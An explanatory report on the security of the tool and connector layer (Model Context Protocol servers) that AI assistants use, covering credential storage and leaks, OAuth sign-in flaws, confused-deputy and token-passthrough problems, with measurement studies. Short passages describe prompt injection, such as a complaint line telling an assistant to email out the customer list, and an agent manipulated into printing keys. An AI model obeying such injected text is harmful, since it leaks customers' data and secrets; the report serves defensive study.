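# Security of the tools and connectors that AI systems use, and why it often has no clear owner

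## What is the tool and connector layer, and who takes part in it?

The tool and connector layer is the software that lets an AI model act on other computer systems, such as email, customer databases and code repositories. A tool is a function outside the model that an AI system can request, such as "search mail" or "update record". A connector is software that links the AI system to an outside service and presents that service's functions as tools. The layer also includes the credentials that connectors hold (passwords, keys and other secrets that prove a right of access) and the programs that run the tool calls. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of these calls to complete a task.

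The layer exists because a language model only produces text. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the first outside connectors for ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that a model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, a current guide for developers, that the model "never runs anything on its own." When an assistant "sends an email", the model writes a short structured request, and another program uses a credential to send the message. Most of the security questions are about that program and that credential.

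### The path of a tool call

Take a company whose customer-service staff use an AI assistant on their desktop computers. An employee asks it to summarise one customer's complaints and draft a reply. The complaints are in the company's customer database and the draft belongs in the employee's mailbox, so the assistant needs a connector to each. The assistant application is the host: the program the user works in, which passes text to and from the model and runs the model's tool calls. The model itself usually runs on a vendor's servers. The request then goes like this:

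1. The host requests a list of tools from each connector. Every tool on the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs it takes. The database connector might offer "list complaints"; the email connector might offer "search mail", "create draft" and "send mail".
2. The employee types the request. The host sends the model its standing instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far.
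3. The model outputs a tool call: the name "list complaints", with the customer's name filled in.
4. The host receives the call and, depending on its settings, shows it to the employee for approval. It then passes the call to the database connector.
5. The connector presents its own credential to the database, runs the query and returns the complaints as text.
6. The host adds that text to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model outputs a second call, "create draft", with a reply written out, and the same trip to the mail service follows.
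7. When the model's output contains no more tool calls, the host displays it as the answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks the loop into five steps, and Anthropic's account matches it. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that the customer's application runs. But for a few tools, such as web search, the AI vendor runs the code on its own servers and the customer's application receives the results.

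OpenAI explains that function definitions go into the system message, the block of text that also carries the application maker's standing instructions. Whoever writes a connector's descriptions therefore writes part of the model's instructions. The complaints also enter the conversation, and they are written by customers whom nobody at the company has vetted. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in material an AI system reads makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer could end a complaint with a line telling the assistant to email the customer list to some address. Before the 2023 launch, OpenAI's own testers had already found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

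The approval in step 4 is the obvious place to catch this. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined the desktop hosts Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. By default the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered an "auto-run" mode that skipped the confirmation. Apart from that prompt, they found no independent check on the model's output. Hosts would even try to run a tool that no longer existed and remained only in the conversation history. The models in those tests are now old, but the check was missing from the hosts, so using a better model would not add it.

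### Connectors, keys and tokens

A company can build a connector any way it likes, but most of the measurements concern connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. These connectors are called MCP servers. The host uses a separate component, called an MCP client, for each server it connects to.

The Model Context Protocol's architecture rules are meant to keep servers separate. The host keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the information it needs, and enforces consent and security policy. The email connector in the example has no access to the database query, though it does receive whatever the model copies into the draft. The model receives a tool's schema and results, but never the connector's code. Only the host handles the whole exchange, and even the host cannot observe what a connector does with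 a request after receiving it.

An MCP server can be local or remote. A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host starts it with a command from a settings file. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, and the settings file needs only its web address. Li and Gao note that the same file may also hold the credentials a server needs, which in practice often means a secret stored in plain text on a laptop.

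Connectors usually get access to a service with one of two kinds of secret, an API key or an access token. An API key is a string of characters that a service issues to a program or an account, and it usually works until someone cancels it. An access token is issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The user signs in at the service and approves the request, and the service's sign-in system issues the token. A token normally expires, and it has a scope, the set of actions and data it permits. An MCP server may tailor its tool list to the scope. For example, it could leave "send mail" off the list if the token permits reading mail but not sending it. A weakness of both keys and tokens is that anyone who has one can usually use it.

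Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used security search engines to find 7,973 live remote servers. About 29% relied on API keys or similar fixed tokens, 30% used OAuth, and the other 41% offered their tools to anyone who connected. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 41% figure is less serious than it sounds. But one was a connector to a real customer database, much like the one in the example. Its owners had meant it for internal use and required no sign-in, so anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

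Many remote connectors need two tokens. The host presents one to the connector, and the connector holds another for the service behind it, which is known as delegated authorization. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully. These were the servers that outsiders could reach and that let new applications register automatically, so the share may differ elsewhere. They also point out that different organisations often build and run the client, the server and the sign-in system behind it.

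### Everyone involved in one drafted reply

Suppose the database connector is a local server that an outside programmer wrote and published as open source. One of the company's developers installed it on staff computers with an API key in the settings file. The email connector is a remote server that an outside firm wrote and runs, and the employee connected a mailbox to it through OAuth. None of this is unusual, and it already involves nine parties.

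| Party | Part in the example |
|---|---|
| Employee | Makes the request, connects the mailbox, approves or refuses tool calls |
| Assistant vendor | Makes the host and supplies the model |
| Connector author | Writes the code and the tool descriptions: the open-source programmer for the database, the outside firm for email |
| Connector operator | Keeps the connector running: the company itself for the database, the outside firm for email |
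| Service provider | Runs the customer database or the mail service, and decides what permissions exist |
| Identity provider | Runs the sign-in service that confirms who the employee is |
| The company's developers | Chose the database connector, installed it and requested its API key |
| Platform team | Runs the assistant for all staff and decides which connectors it may load |
| Security team | Sets the rules, watches the logs, responds to incidents |

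The customer is not in the table because they play no part in the set-up, although their data passes through it.

The credentials are spread just as widely.

| Credential | Issuer | Holder | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's company login | Identity provider | Employee | The company's administrators |
| Session with the assistant | Assistant vendor | Host | Vendor, platform team |
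| API key for the customer database | Database provider, at a developer's request | Settings file on each staff computer | The company's database administrators, database provider |
| Access token for the email connector | Connector operator's sign-in server | Host | Connector operator |
| Access token for the mailbox | Mail provider, after the employee consents | Connector operator | Employee, the company's mail administrators, mail provider |
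| Client secret, by which the email connector identifies itself to the mail provider | Mail provider | Connector operator | Mail provider, connector operator |

The employee sees one assistant, but it relies on six credentials from five issuers. The two that the operator uses to open the mailbox are on computers the company does not control. If the employee removes the email connector, the host can discard its own token, but the operator may well keep the mailbox token until someone revokes it at the mail provider, and the employee may not know that token exists. The company can cancel the database key at any time, but every copy of the database connector uses the same key, so cancelling it cuts off the whole department.

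### From plugins to a shared standard

Connectors for chatbots reached the public on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users turn on plugins. The first outside plugins came from twelve organisations, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Each plugin had a small file that described it once for people and once for the model. OpenAI expected open standards for this kind of interface to emerge and was working on an early attempt at one.

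The standard that caught on, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), came from a competitor, Anthropic. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic argued in November 2024 that connected systems were hard to scale because every new data source needed its own custom connector. It released MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. At first, Anthropic's desktop application supported only local servers. The first version of the standard did not require remote servers to have any sign-in, but later versions added rules for it.

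The number of connectors grew quickly. Anthropic's directory for its Claude assistant listed just over 75 in December 2025, when the company donated the MCP standard (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025), and more than 950 by the following July (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). The standard went to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded together under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) put the number of published MCP servers at more than 10,000. The donation settled who looks after the standard, but not who looks after those servers, each of which has, or once had, its own author and operator.

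The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change is that each request now carries everything a server needs to handle it, so operators can spread the traffic over many ordinary web servers. It also tightens sign-in and puts the name of the requested tool where a company's gateway (a service that checks, logs and can block the company's tool calls) can easily read it. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, after which staff get access through their existing company groups. In the example, an administrator would then decide whether to connect the mailboxes, instead of the employee.

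### Three senses of "owning" a connector

Owning a connector can mean doing the work on it, having the authority to change or stop it, or answering for the result. In a small firm, one person may do all three. With the database connector in the example, fixing a bug falls to the open-source programmer, who has no duty to the company and may have lost interest. The platform team can remove the connector from every computer, but may not know that a developer installed it. If the records leak, the company has to answer to its customers, probably through a manager who is unfamiliar with MCP. A connector has an owner in the full sense only when the person or team that must answer for its security can also change or stop it, even if others do the daily work.

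Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tool calls, requires a server to validate its inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up its outputs. A client should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a human should always be able to refuse a call. (In a technical standard, "must" is binding, as it is for the server's duties, while "should" leaves room for exceptions.) The specification assigns these duties to software and does not cover which company, or which team inside it, has to make sure the software meets them.

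Security planners split the layer up as well. *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a grid that Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, wrote with Sounil Yu to help organisations assign ownership of their AI defences. The grid has eight classes of asset, and the connector layer falls into at least three. MCP clients go with the coding and orchestration tools on users' devices, the channels and gateways that carry tool calls go under traffic, and keys, scopes and chains of delegation go under agent identities. Zeltser and Yu merge two classes when the same team defends both with the same category of tools. They kept these three separate, so a company that follows the grid could easily end up with three teams, each responsible for part of the email connector.

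## Where are connector credentials kept, and how do they leak?

In the customer-service example, the key to the customer database is stored in a settings file on every staff computer, and the token for the mailbox is stored on a server that an outside firm runs. Copies of these credentials also end up in environment variables, code repositories, logs and the text that the model reads, often by accident. Theft is hard to notice because the original credential still works after a thief copies it.

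### Files and variables on the user's machine

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, reported that Claude Desktop on macOS created its settings file with permissions that let every account and program on the computer read it, including any keys stored there in plain text. A thief could get the file through malware that checks well-known locations, a flaw in an unrelated program, another account on a shared computer, or a cloud backup. On some machines, other accounts could both read and change the file where a community-made connector for the design tool Figma saved its token. An attacker could replace that token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim would then save confidential designs to the attacker's account.

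Trail of Bits looked at a handful of products and did not estimate how common the problem was. But the article prints the commands, so anyone with the same software could repeat the check in a minute. Tighter file permissions would stop only some of these thefts, because a program normally has all the rights of the user who starts it. Every MCP tool on the machine can therefore read the settings file and see every other tool's credentials, as Infosecurity Magazine points out in *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers*. If an employee in the example installed a second connector to convert documents, that connector could read the key to the customer database.

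Many connectors read their key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. That value is often stored in a ".env" file, a plain text list of secrets in the project folder. For *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 of them (48%) came with advice to use a .env file. The other 52% were not necessarily safer. Oliveira and Fiser describe the alternative as writing the key directly into the settings file, and they object to both methods because each puts many secrets in one place. The 48% figure counts recommendations rather than leaks, and outsiders can't reproduce it because the article explains how the servers were sorted in only one sentence.

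The best-known figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. Astrix searched the code-sharing site GitHub and downloaded the README file (the page of instructions) from 5,205 repositories. A language model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials, 53% as relying on static secrets such as API keys, and 8.5% as using OAuth. Of the servers with API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

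Skverer describes the searches and questions in enough detail for someone to repeat them, and acknowledges the weak points. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. Skverer also thinks the model probably got the yes-or-no question behind the 88% wrong in many cases. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on sign-in for agents, repeats the figure without this warning. For another 26% of servers, the model found a mention of credentials but could not name the type. Among the servers where it could, about six in seven used static secrets, which is probably the most useful result. This doesn't conflict with the 30% OAuth share that Zhou and colleagues measured among live remote servers, because they tested how a host signs in to a connector, whereas Astrix looked mainly at how a connector signs in to the service behind it.

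Trend Micro and Astrix, which both sell products for this problem, have each published a free script that fetches the key from an encrypted store just before the connector starts. Astrix's script puts the key into an environment variable, where it stays while the connector runs, so Skverer goes too far in writing that no exposed secrets remain on the machine. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists an attack that could expose the key, in which an attacker manipulates an agent that has a tool for printing environment variables. A credential broker would prevent this by making the call itself, so that the agent never holds the key.

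Reading a file or a variable normally leaves no record, so neither the user nor the security team is likely to notice the theft of a credential. One large theft, by the malware Shai-Hulud 2, did leave data behind. The malware spread through packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines, more than half of them build servers, which assemble and test software automatically. The data contained 33,185 different secrets of every kind, not only connector credentials, and at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting a key from the settings file may well leave about seven copies elsewhere.

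### Code repositories

Developers share code through Git, which keeps every earlier version of every file. If a settings file is in the project folder, they can easily upload it to GitHub with the rest of the project. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, partly blames the setup guides for several popular MCP servers, which show the key or database password typed directly into the settings. It counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related settings files that people had put on public GitHub during 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when it found them.

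That 8.8% is best treated as a minimum, since an outsider cannot test many kinds of secret, such as the password to a database that only a company's own network can reach. A later count by Hush Security gives an idea of how many such secrets there are. Hush searched about 82,000 settings files and found a secret written out in 12% of the places where a credential belonged, according to *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (Help Net Security, 2026). More than half of those secrets had no format that would identify the issuer, and 31% were tokens for companies' internal MCP servers. Hush did not test any of them, so some may no longer have worked. It also kept no raw values, which protects the owners but prevents anyone from rechecking how it told secrets from harmless strings.

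Deleting a secret from a file leaves it in the file's earlier versions, which anyone who can read the repository can also read. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files that held credentials, and in 243 cases found a secret that someone had since removed from the current version.

In November 2026 attention turned to another file, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to store settings in the project folder. Claude Code asks before it runs most commands on the developer's computer. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command in this file, including any database password in the command. The security firm Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, of which 1,122 held 1,379 different secrets, as iTnews reported in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. More than a third of the secrets were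 for direct access to a database. Apiiro did not test them, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

GitGuardian then counted everything uploaded since January 2025, including since-deleted files. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when it detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and was down to 959 by October, and GitGuardian does not know why.

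When Claude Code creates the file, it tries to keep it private by adding it to a list of files that Git should ignore. But, as GitLab explains in *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, that list is stored on one developer's laptop and isn't shared with the project. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued that because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, the exposed files must be ones that people had created and uploaded by hand. The evidence is against this as a general explanation. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases, and in all of them the secret was in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of the 1,105 projects that Apiiro traced, Claude was a named co-author of a change to the file. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks.

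The same file also ends up in finished software. In April 2026 the security firm Lakera examined about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them, with credentials in 33 files, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). GitGuardian found a single token in 559 versions of one ready-to-run software image. Removing credentials from the original project doesn't remove them from these copies.

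Public code is the only place where a stranger can notice the leak and warn someone. In 2025, GitGuardian sent 2.5 million automatic emails to people who had just uploaded a secret, though the person who uploaded a key may not be the one who can cancel it. Warnings also often go unanswered. When GitGuardian and Google traced leaked encryption keys to 600 organisations and wrote to them, fewer than 10% replied. Sites such as GitHub and GitLab can also block an upload that contains a secret, if their software recognises it. Scanners look mostly for the formats that large providers use, and a password in the middle of a command looks like any other word. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, each caught between 50% and 60% of the 1,122 files that Apiiro had found, and both missed 215 of them. Private repositories, which fewer outsiders see, seem to be worse. GitGuardian found at least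 one secret in 32% of internal repositories, compared with under 6% of public ones.

### Logs and the model's context

Some users type the key into the chat and let the model pass it to the connector. Trail of Bits found a tool built for this, Superargs. The key then becomes part of the conversation and may remain on disk. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf, for example, kept conversation logs that every account on the computer could read. Cybernews reported in *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* that Apiiro found secrets in saved chat transcripts and in the notes that agents keep for later sessions, and that developers had uploaded those files too.

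A key can also reach the model without anyone typing it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are bundles of written instructions and small programs that an agent loads for a particular job. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, filtered them for suspicious code and text, and ran the suspicious ones in an isolated environment with dummy credentials. They found that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) leaked credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 leaked them through carelessness.

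The usual cause was debugging output. Programmers looking for a bug often have a program print its working values, sometimes including a key, to their own screen. This used to be fairly harmless, but an agent's software feeds whatever a program prints back to the model, so the key enters the conversation, and a user or an attacker can get it by asking. Such printing accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues recorded. They released their data, so others can check how they classified the vulnerabilities, which most of the commercial counts don't allow. Their sample shows what is on the marketplace, but not how many people use the leaky skills.

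Build servers can also leak credentials. Microsoft (2026) found that a version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's build system could expose the secrets there when the agent processed text from outsiders. Whoever reads the full record of the tool calls is best placed to notice a key in the model's context, but in a busy office there may be no one who reads it.

### Central stores run by a vendor

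Remote connectors store keys with the operator instead of on staff computers. This removes most of the risks above for the employee, but it gives a thief one place to attack instead of hundreds. Smithery, a popular registry (a catalogue from which people find and install connectors), also hosts MCP servers for its users. GitGuardian's researchers found that a mistake in how Smithery handled file paths exposed an internal token with far too many rights. An attacker could have used that token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

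GitGuardian describes what the flaw allowed and reports no theft. If there had been one, Smithery would have been in the best position to detect it. Its customers could have checked the access records of their own databases and mail services, but those would have shown a familiar connector using a valid key. The company in the example likewise depends on the email connector's operator to notice a break-in and tell the company about it.

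### Lifetime and scope decide the damage

Suppose the company can give the database connector either a token that can only read complaints and expires after an hour, or an administrator key that never expires.

| | One-hour, read-only token | Permanent administrator key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies it 20 minutes after issue | 40 minutes of access | Access until someone cancels the key |
| A thief finds it in a public repository the next day | No access | Full access |
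| What the thief can do | Read complaints | Read, change or delete everything, and create new accounts |
| What the company must do | Work out which complaints the thief read | Cancel the key, remove the thief's accounts, repair the data and give every computer a new key |

The short lifetime makes a token almost harmless if it leaks slowly, through an old version in Git, a forgotten log or a backup. It protects much less against a thief who is already on the machine. At ten records a second, 40 minutes is enough to copy 24,000 complaints, and malware that stays on the computer can take the next token too. Many OAuth connectors also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that they exchange for new access tokens, and a thief who gets it is not limited to the hour. The narrow scope limits what a fast thief can take, because the token gives access only to complaints.

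The credentials people leak look more like the administrator key. Of the secrets Hush found, 24% were of types that are both broad in scope and permanent by design. Of the secrets whose scope Hush could determine, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the secrets whose issuer had a known policy on expiry, 80% did not expire by default.

A company that has to use a permanent key can still limit its life by rotating it, which means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that Baron (2026) wrote up for the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, 33% did not know how often their organisation rotates the credentials its agents use. Another 9% answered rarely or never, 21% monthly or less often, 17% daily or weekly, and 20% continuously or at every use. Aembit, which sells access management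 for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 33% may also overstate the problem a little, since 18% of the respondents' organisations used no agents, and a person can be unsure about something a colleague handles well.

GitGuardian's evidence is harder to dispute because the company tested the keys themselves. In January 2026 it retried credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working then. More than 64% still worked. It says companies are afraid to cancel a key because build systems, several repositories and outside vendors all have the same one, and anything still using it would stop working. To rotate the database key in the example, someone would have to know every computer that holds a copy, and the developer who installed the connector may be the only person who ever knew that.

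## How does sign-in between assistant, connector and service go wrong?

OAuth lets a company replace permanent keys with tokens that expire and permit only certain actions, but it requires a longer series of exchanges. Programs that belong to several companies pass secrets to one another, partly through the user's browser, and each has to check that it is dealing with the right party. Most of the sign-in flaws that researchers have found in connectors result from a missing check.

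### Two sign-ins for one mailbox

In the customer-service example, the employee connects a mailbox to the assistant through an email connector that an outside firm runs. The connector has a sign-in server and the mail provider has another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays out the exchange between assistant and connector. With the mail provider's part added, it goes like this:

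1. Discovery: the assistant calls the connector without a token. The connector refuses, and its reply gives the address of a short document that identifies its sign-in server. The assistant fetches the document, and then fetches that server's list of addresses for signing in and collecting tokens.
2. Client registration: the assistant gets a client ID, which identifies it to the sign-in server, and declares a redirect address, where the employee's browser should go afterwards.
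3. Request: the assistant opens the sign-in page in the employee's browser. The link contains the client ID, the redirect address, the scopes the assistant wants and the address of the connector the token is for.
4. Consent: the employee signs in, reads which application wants access to what, and approves.
5. Second loop: the connector still has no access to the mailbox, so it sends the browser on to the mail provider. Here the connector is the application that wants access. The employee approves again, and the connector gets a token for the mailbox.
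6. Authorization code: the connector's sign-in server sends the browser to the redirect address with a code, a short-lived string that stands for the employee's approval.
7. Exchange: the assistant sends the code directly to the sign-in server, outside the browser, and receives an access token for the connector.
8. Use: the assistant attaches this token to every request. The connector checks it and then uses the mailbox token to do the work.

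Step 5 is delegated authorization, which most servers in the Fudan University study below use. A local connector, like the one for the customer database, skips the whole procedure because, under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment.

The scopes in step 3 can be broader than the task needs. The connector should specify which scopes the assistant should request. If it doesn't, the assistant should request every scope the connector advertises. When a later task needs more, the assistant should request the old scopes along with the new ones to avoid losing any. As a result, a connection tends to gain permissions over long use.

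### What each check ties together

The code in step 6 travels through the browser, where another program on the computer can sometimes pick it up. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless to the thief. Before step 3, the assistant generates a long random string called the verifier and computes a challenge from it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function. The same input always gives the same output, but there is no practical way to work out the input from the output. BASE64URL only rewrites the result in characters that a web address can carry. The assistant puts the challenge in the sign-in link and keeps the verifier secret until step 7, when it sends the verifier along with the code. The sign-in server then hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who has copied both the link and the code still lacks the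 verifier. OAuth also has a weaker "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who has seen the link also has the verifier.

An ordinary website can prove its identity with a client secret stored on its own server. An assistant on a laptop can't hide a secret from the laptop's owner or from malware, so it relies much more heavily on PKCE. But PKCE only links the authorization code to the program that requested it. Other checks cover the rest of the chain, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes most of them.

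| Check | What it ties together | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered redirect address | The client ID and the place where the code goes | The sign-in server sends the code to an attacker |
| Consent page | The approval and a particular application | The employee approves an application they cannot identify |
| State, a random value in the link that must come back unchanged | The browser's return and the request this user started | An attacker slips a different sign-in into the employee's session |
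| PKCE | The code and the program that requested it | A thief exchanges a stolen code for a token |
| Single-use code | One code and one exchange | Someone who finds an old code gets another token |
| Issuer | The answer and the sign-in server the assistant chose | The assistant sends one server's code to another server |
| Audience | The token and one connector | A token for one connector works at another |

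In the example, the assistant vendor has to get some of these right, and the connector operator has to get others right. The employee's company controls none of them.

### The Fudan University measurement

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, ran the most detailed test of these checks so far. Of the 7,973 live remote servers they found, about 41% required no sign-in and 2,428 used OAuth. To test the OAuth servers in bulk, the team needed ones with dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself automatically, and 1,118 advertised it. They excluded 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no sign-in, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved oddly, which left 119.

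The team connected to each server with VS Code's Copilot assistant and recorded the traffic. Their software checked the recordings for missing protections. It also changed single values in the requests, such as the redirect address, to see whether the server would reject the change. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers dismissed 54 after checking by hand. Each of the 119 servers had at least one of the remaining 325 flaws.

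| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect address from anyone | 114 | 95.8% |
| Sign-in server accepts requests with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page does not display the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% |
| Sign-in server accepts a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Sign-in server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
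| First loop uses PKCE but the second does not | 12 | 10.1% |
| Second loop carries a return address that an attacker can change | 7 | 5.9% |
| Sign-in server accepts the same code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| State is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

The counts by type add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, and the paper does not explain the difference. The two registration flaws together affected 115 servers (96.6%). Only 81 servers had a second loop, and 18 of those (22%) had a flaw in it.

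The 96.6% figure needs careful interpretation because all 119 servers were in the test for allowing dynamic registration, a feature more or less intended to accept unknown clients. An unfamiliar redirect address does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous when an attacker sends an employee a sign-in link and the employee approves the request. The consent page is the last defence against this, so the missing redirect address on 60.5% of consent pages is probably the more serious finding.

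The missing PKCE checks are easier to fix. The sign-in server has to refuse requests without a PKCE challenge, because an attacker who writes the sign-in link can leave the challenge out, even if the assistant always uses PKCE. One connector, which can edit and delete a user's documents, would send codes to an unregistered address and exchange them without PKCE, so an attacker could take over the account of anyone who approved a forged link. Zhou and colleagues confirmed attacks that combine flaws in this way only with test accounts and in controlled environments. Nine of the flaws they reported now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

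The sample leaves out some of the servers most likely to be well run. The team could not test 573 servers, 316 of which were behind enterprise access controls, and the search engines used to find candidates miss servers on private networks. Every server tested had a flaw, but flaws are also common in ordinary OAuth. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 sign-in providers left at least one known threat open. In that study, attempts to weaken PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers, although the two samples are not closely comparable.

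### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write files in a directory where the computer's operators kept their billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf.

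An email connector can make the same mistake. It usually uses a single client ID at the mail provider for every assistant and customer. Once the employee has approved that ID, the mail provider may remember the approval in the browser and skip the consent page next time. Suppose an attacker registers a program with the connector and gets the employee to click a sign-in link. If the mail provider skips the consent page, the connector sends the resulting code to the attacker's program, which the employee never approved.

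The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the connector to prevent this. Before it sends the browser to the mail provider, the connector must display its own consent page for each new program that shows the program's name, the scopes and the redirect address. It must also record approvals separately for each program.

Some connectors act as the sign-in provider themselves, partly because assistants expect to register automatically and many established sign-in services, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, do not allow it. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes how servers built with FastMCP, a popular framework, do this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports account-takeover flaws of this kind in vendors' remote servers, which the vendors fixed in late September 2025.

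### Tokens that work in the wrong place

A connector can avoid the second loop by forwarding the token it receives from the assistant to the service behind it. The MCP rules forbid this practice, which is called token passthrough. When a connector does this, the mail provider's records may show the connector's requests as coming from someone else, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Limits that depend on knowing who is calling may also fail. If the connector does not check where a token came from, a thief with a stolen token can use the connector to extract data.

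A connector must accept only tokens that its sign-in server issued for it, and must use a separate token for the service behind it. The first requirement depends on the sign-in server correctly marking which connector each token is for. Endor Labs' *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* describes a version of FastMCP that ignored the connector address in the assistant's request and issued the token for a more general base address. Several connectors under that address could then accept one another's tokens.

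Outsiders can find token passthrough in source code fairly reliably. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan checked by hand 42 results flagged for sending a caller's token straight into an outgoing request, and 33 were real. For command injection, where outside text ends up running as a command, only 7 of 42 were real. Kraishan also read 120 files the scanner had passed as clean and found two problems, both token passthrough.

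### One caller's permission, another caller's request

Suppose the company moves the database connector from staff computers to one shared server. The first employee signs in, and the connector stores that sign-in. If the connector then uses it for every request, anyone who can reach the server has the first employee's access. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP servers, ran some of the tools where the code alone was inconclusive, and classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure.

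That figure includes problems other than caller confusion. By the paper's breakdown, 1,279 of the insecure servers had tools with no authorization check, so there was no earlier permission to reuse. Roughly 1,600 to 1,900 servers stored a sign-in or checked it inconsistently. The researchers also used a program that makes local servers reachable like remote ones. A missing check matters less on a local server, because normally only the assistant that starts the server can talk to it.

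A Slack connector and a connector for Amazon cloud costs each signed in with a powerful credential at startup, then used it for every caller. Slack would receive valid requests from a familiar account and could not identify who had made them. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

MCP's official Python development kit had a related flaw. Servers used to give each connection a session ID, but the kit did not check that later requests in a session came from whoever had started it. GitLab lists every version before 1.27.2 as affected. Session IDs were random, so an attacker would have had to find a valid one in a log or in network traffic, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*. The fixed version records who created each session.

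### The flaw in the official Python kit

A more serious flaw in the same kit affected assistants rather than connectors. In the discovery step, the connector specifies which sign-in server the assistant should use, so a malicious connector can specify one that the attacker runs. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), citing the maintainers' advisory, reported that the kit did not always check the server specified. An affected application could send the attacker its client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier.

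PKCE gave no protection here because the application itself handed over the verifier. The employee would have had little chance of noticing. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, says the sign-in page was real and only the exchange afterwards went to the wrong place. Two of the kit's sign-in methods are for programs that run unattended, and these required no one's approval. Cycode demonstrated the complete theft in a test. The security researcher felixbillieres describes a similar missing check in an MCP development kit.

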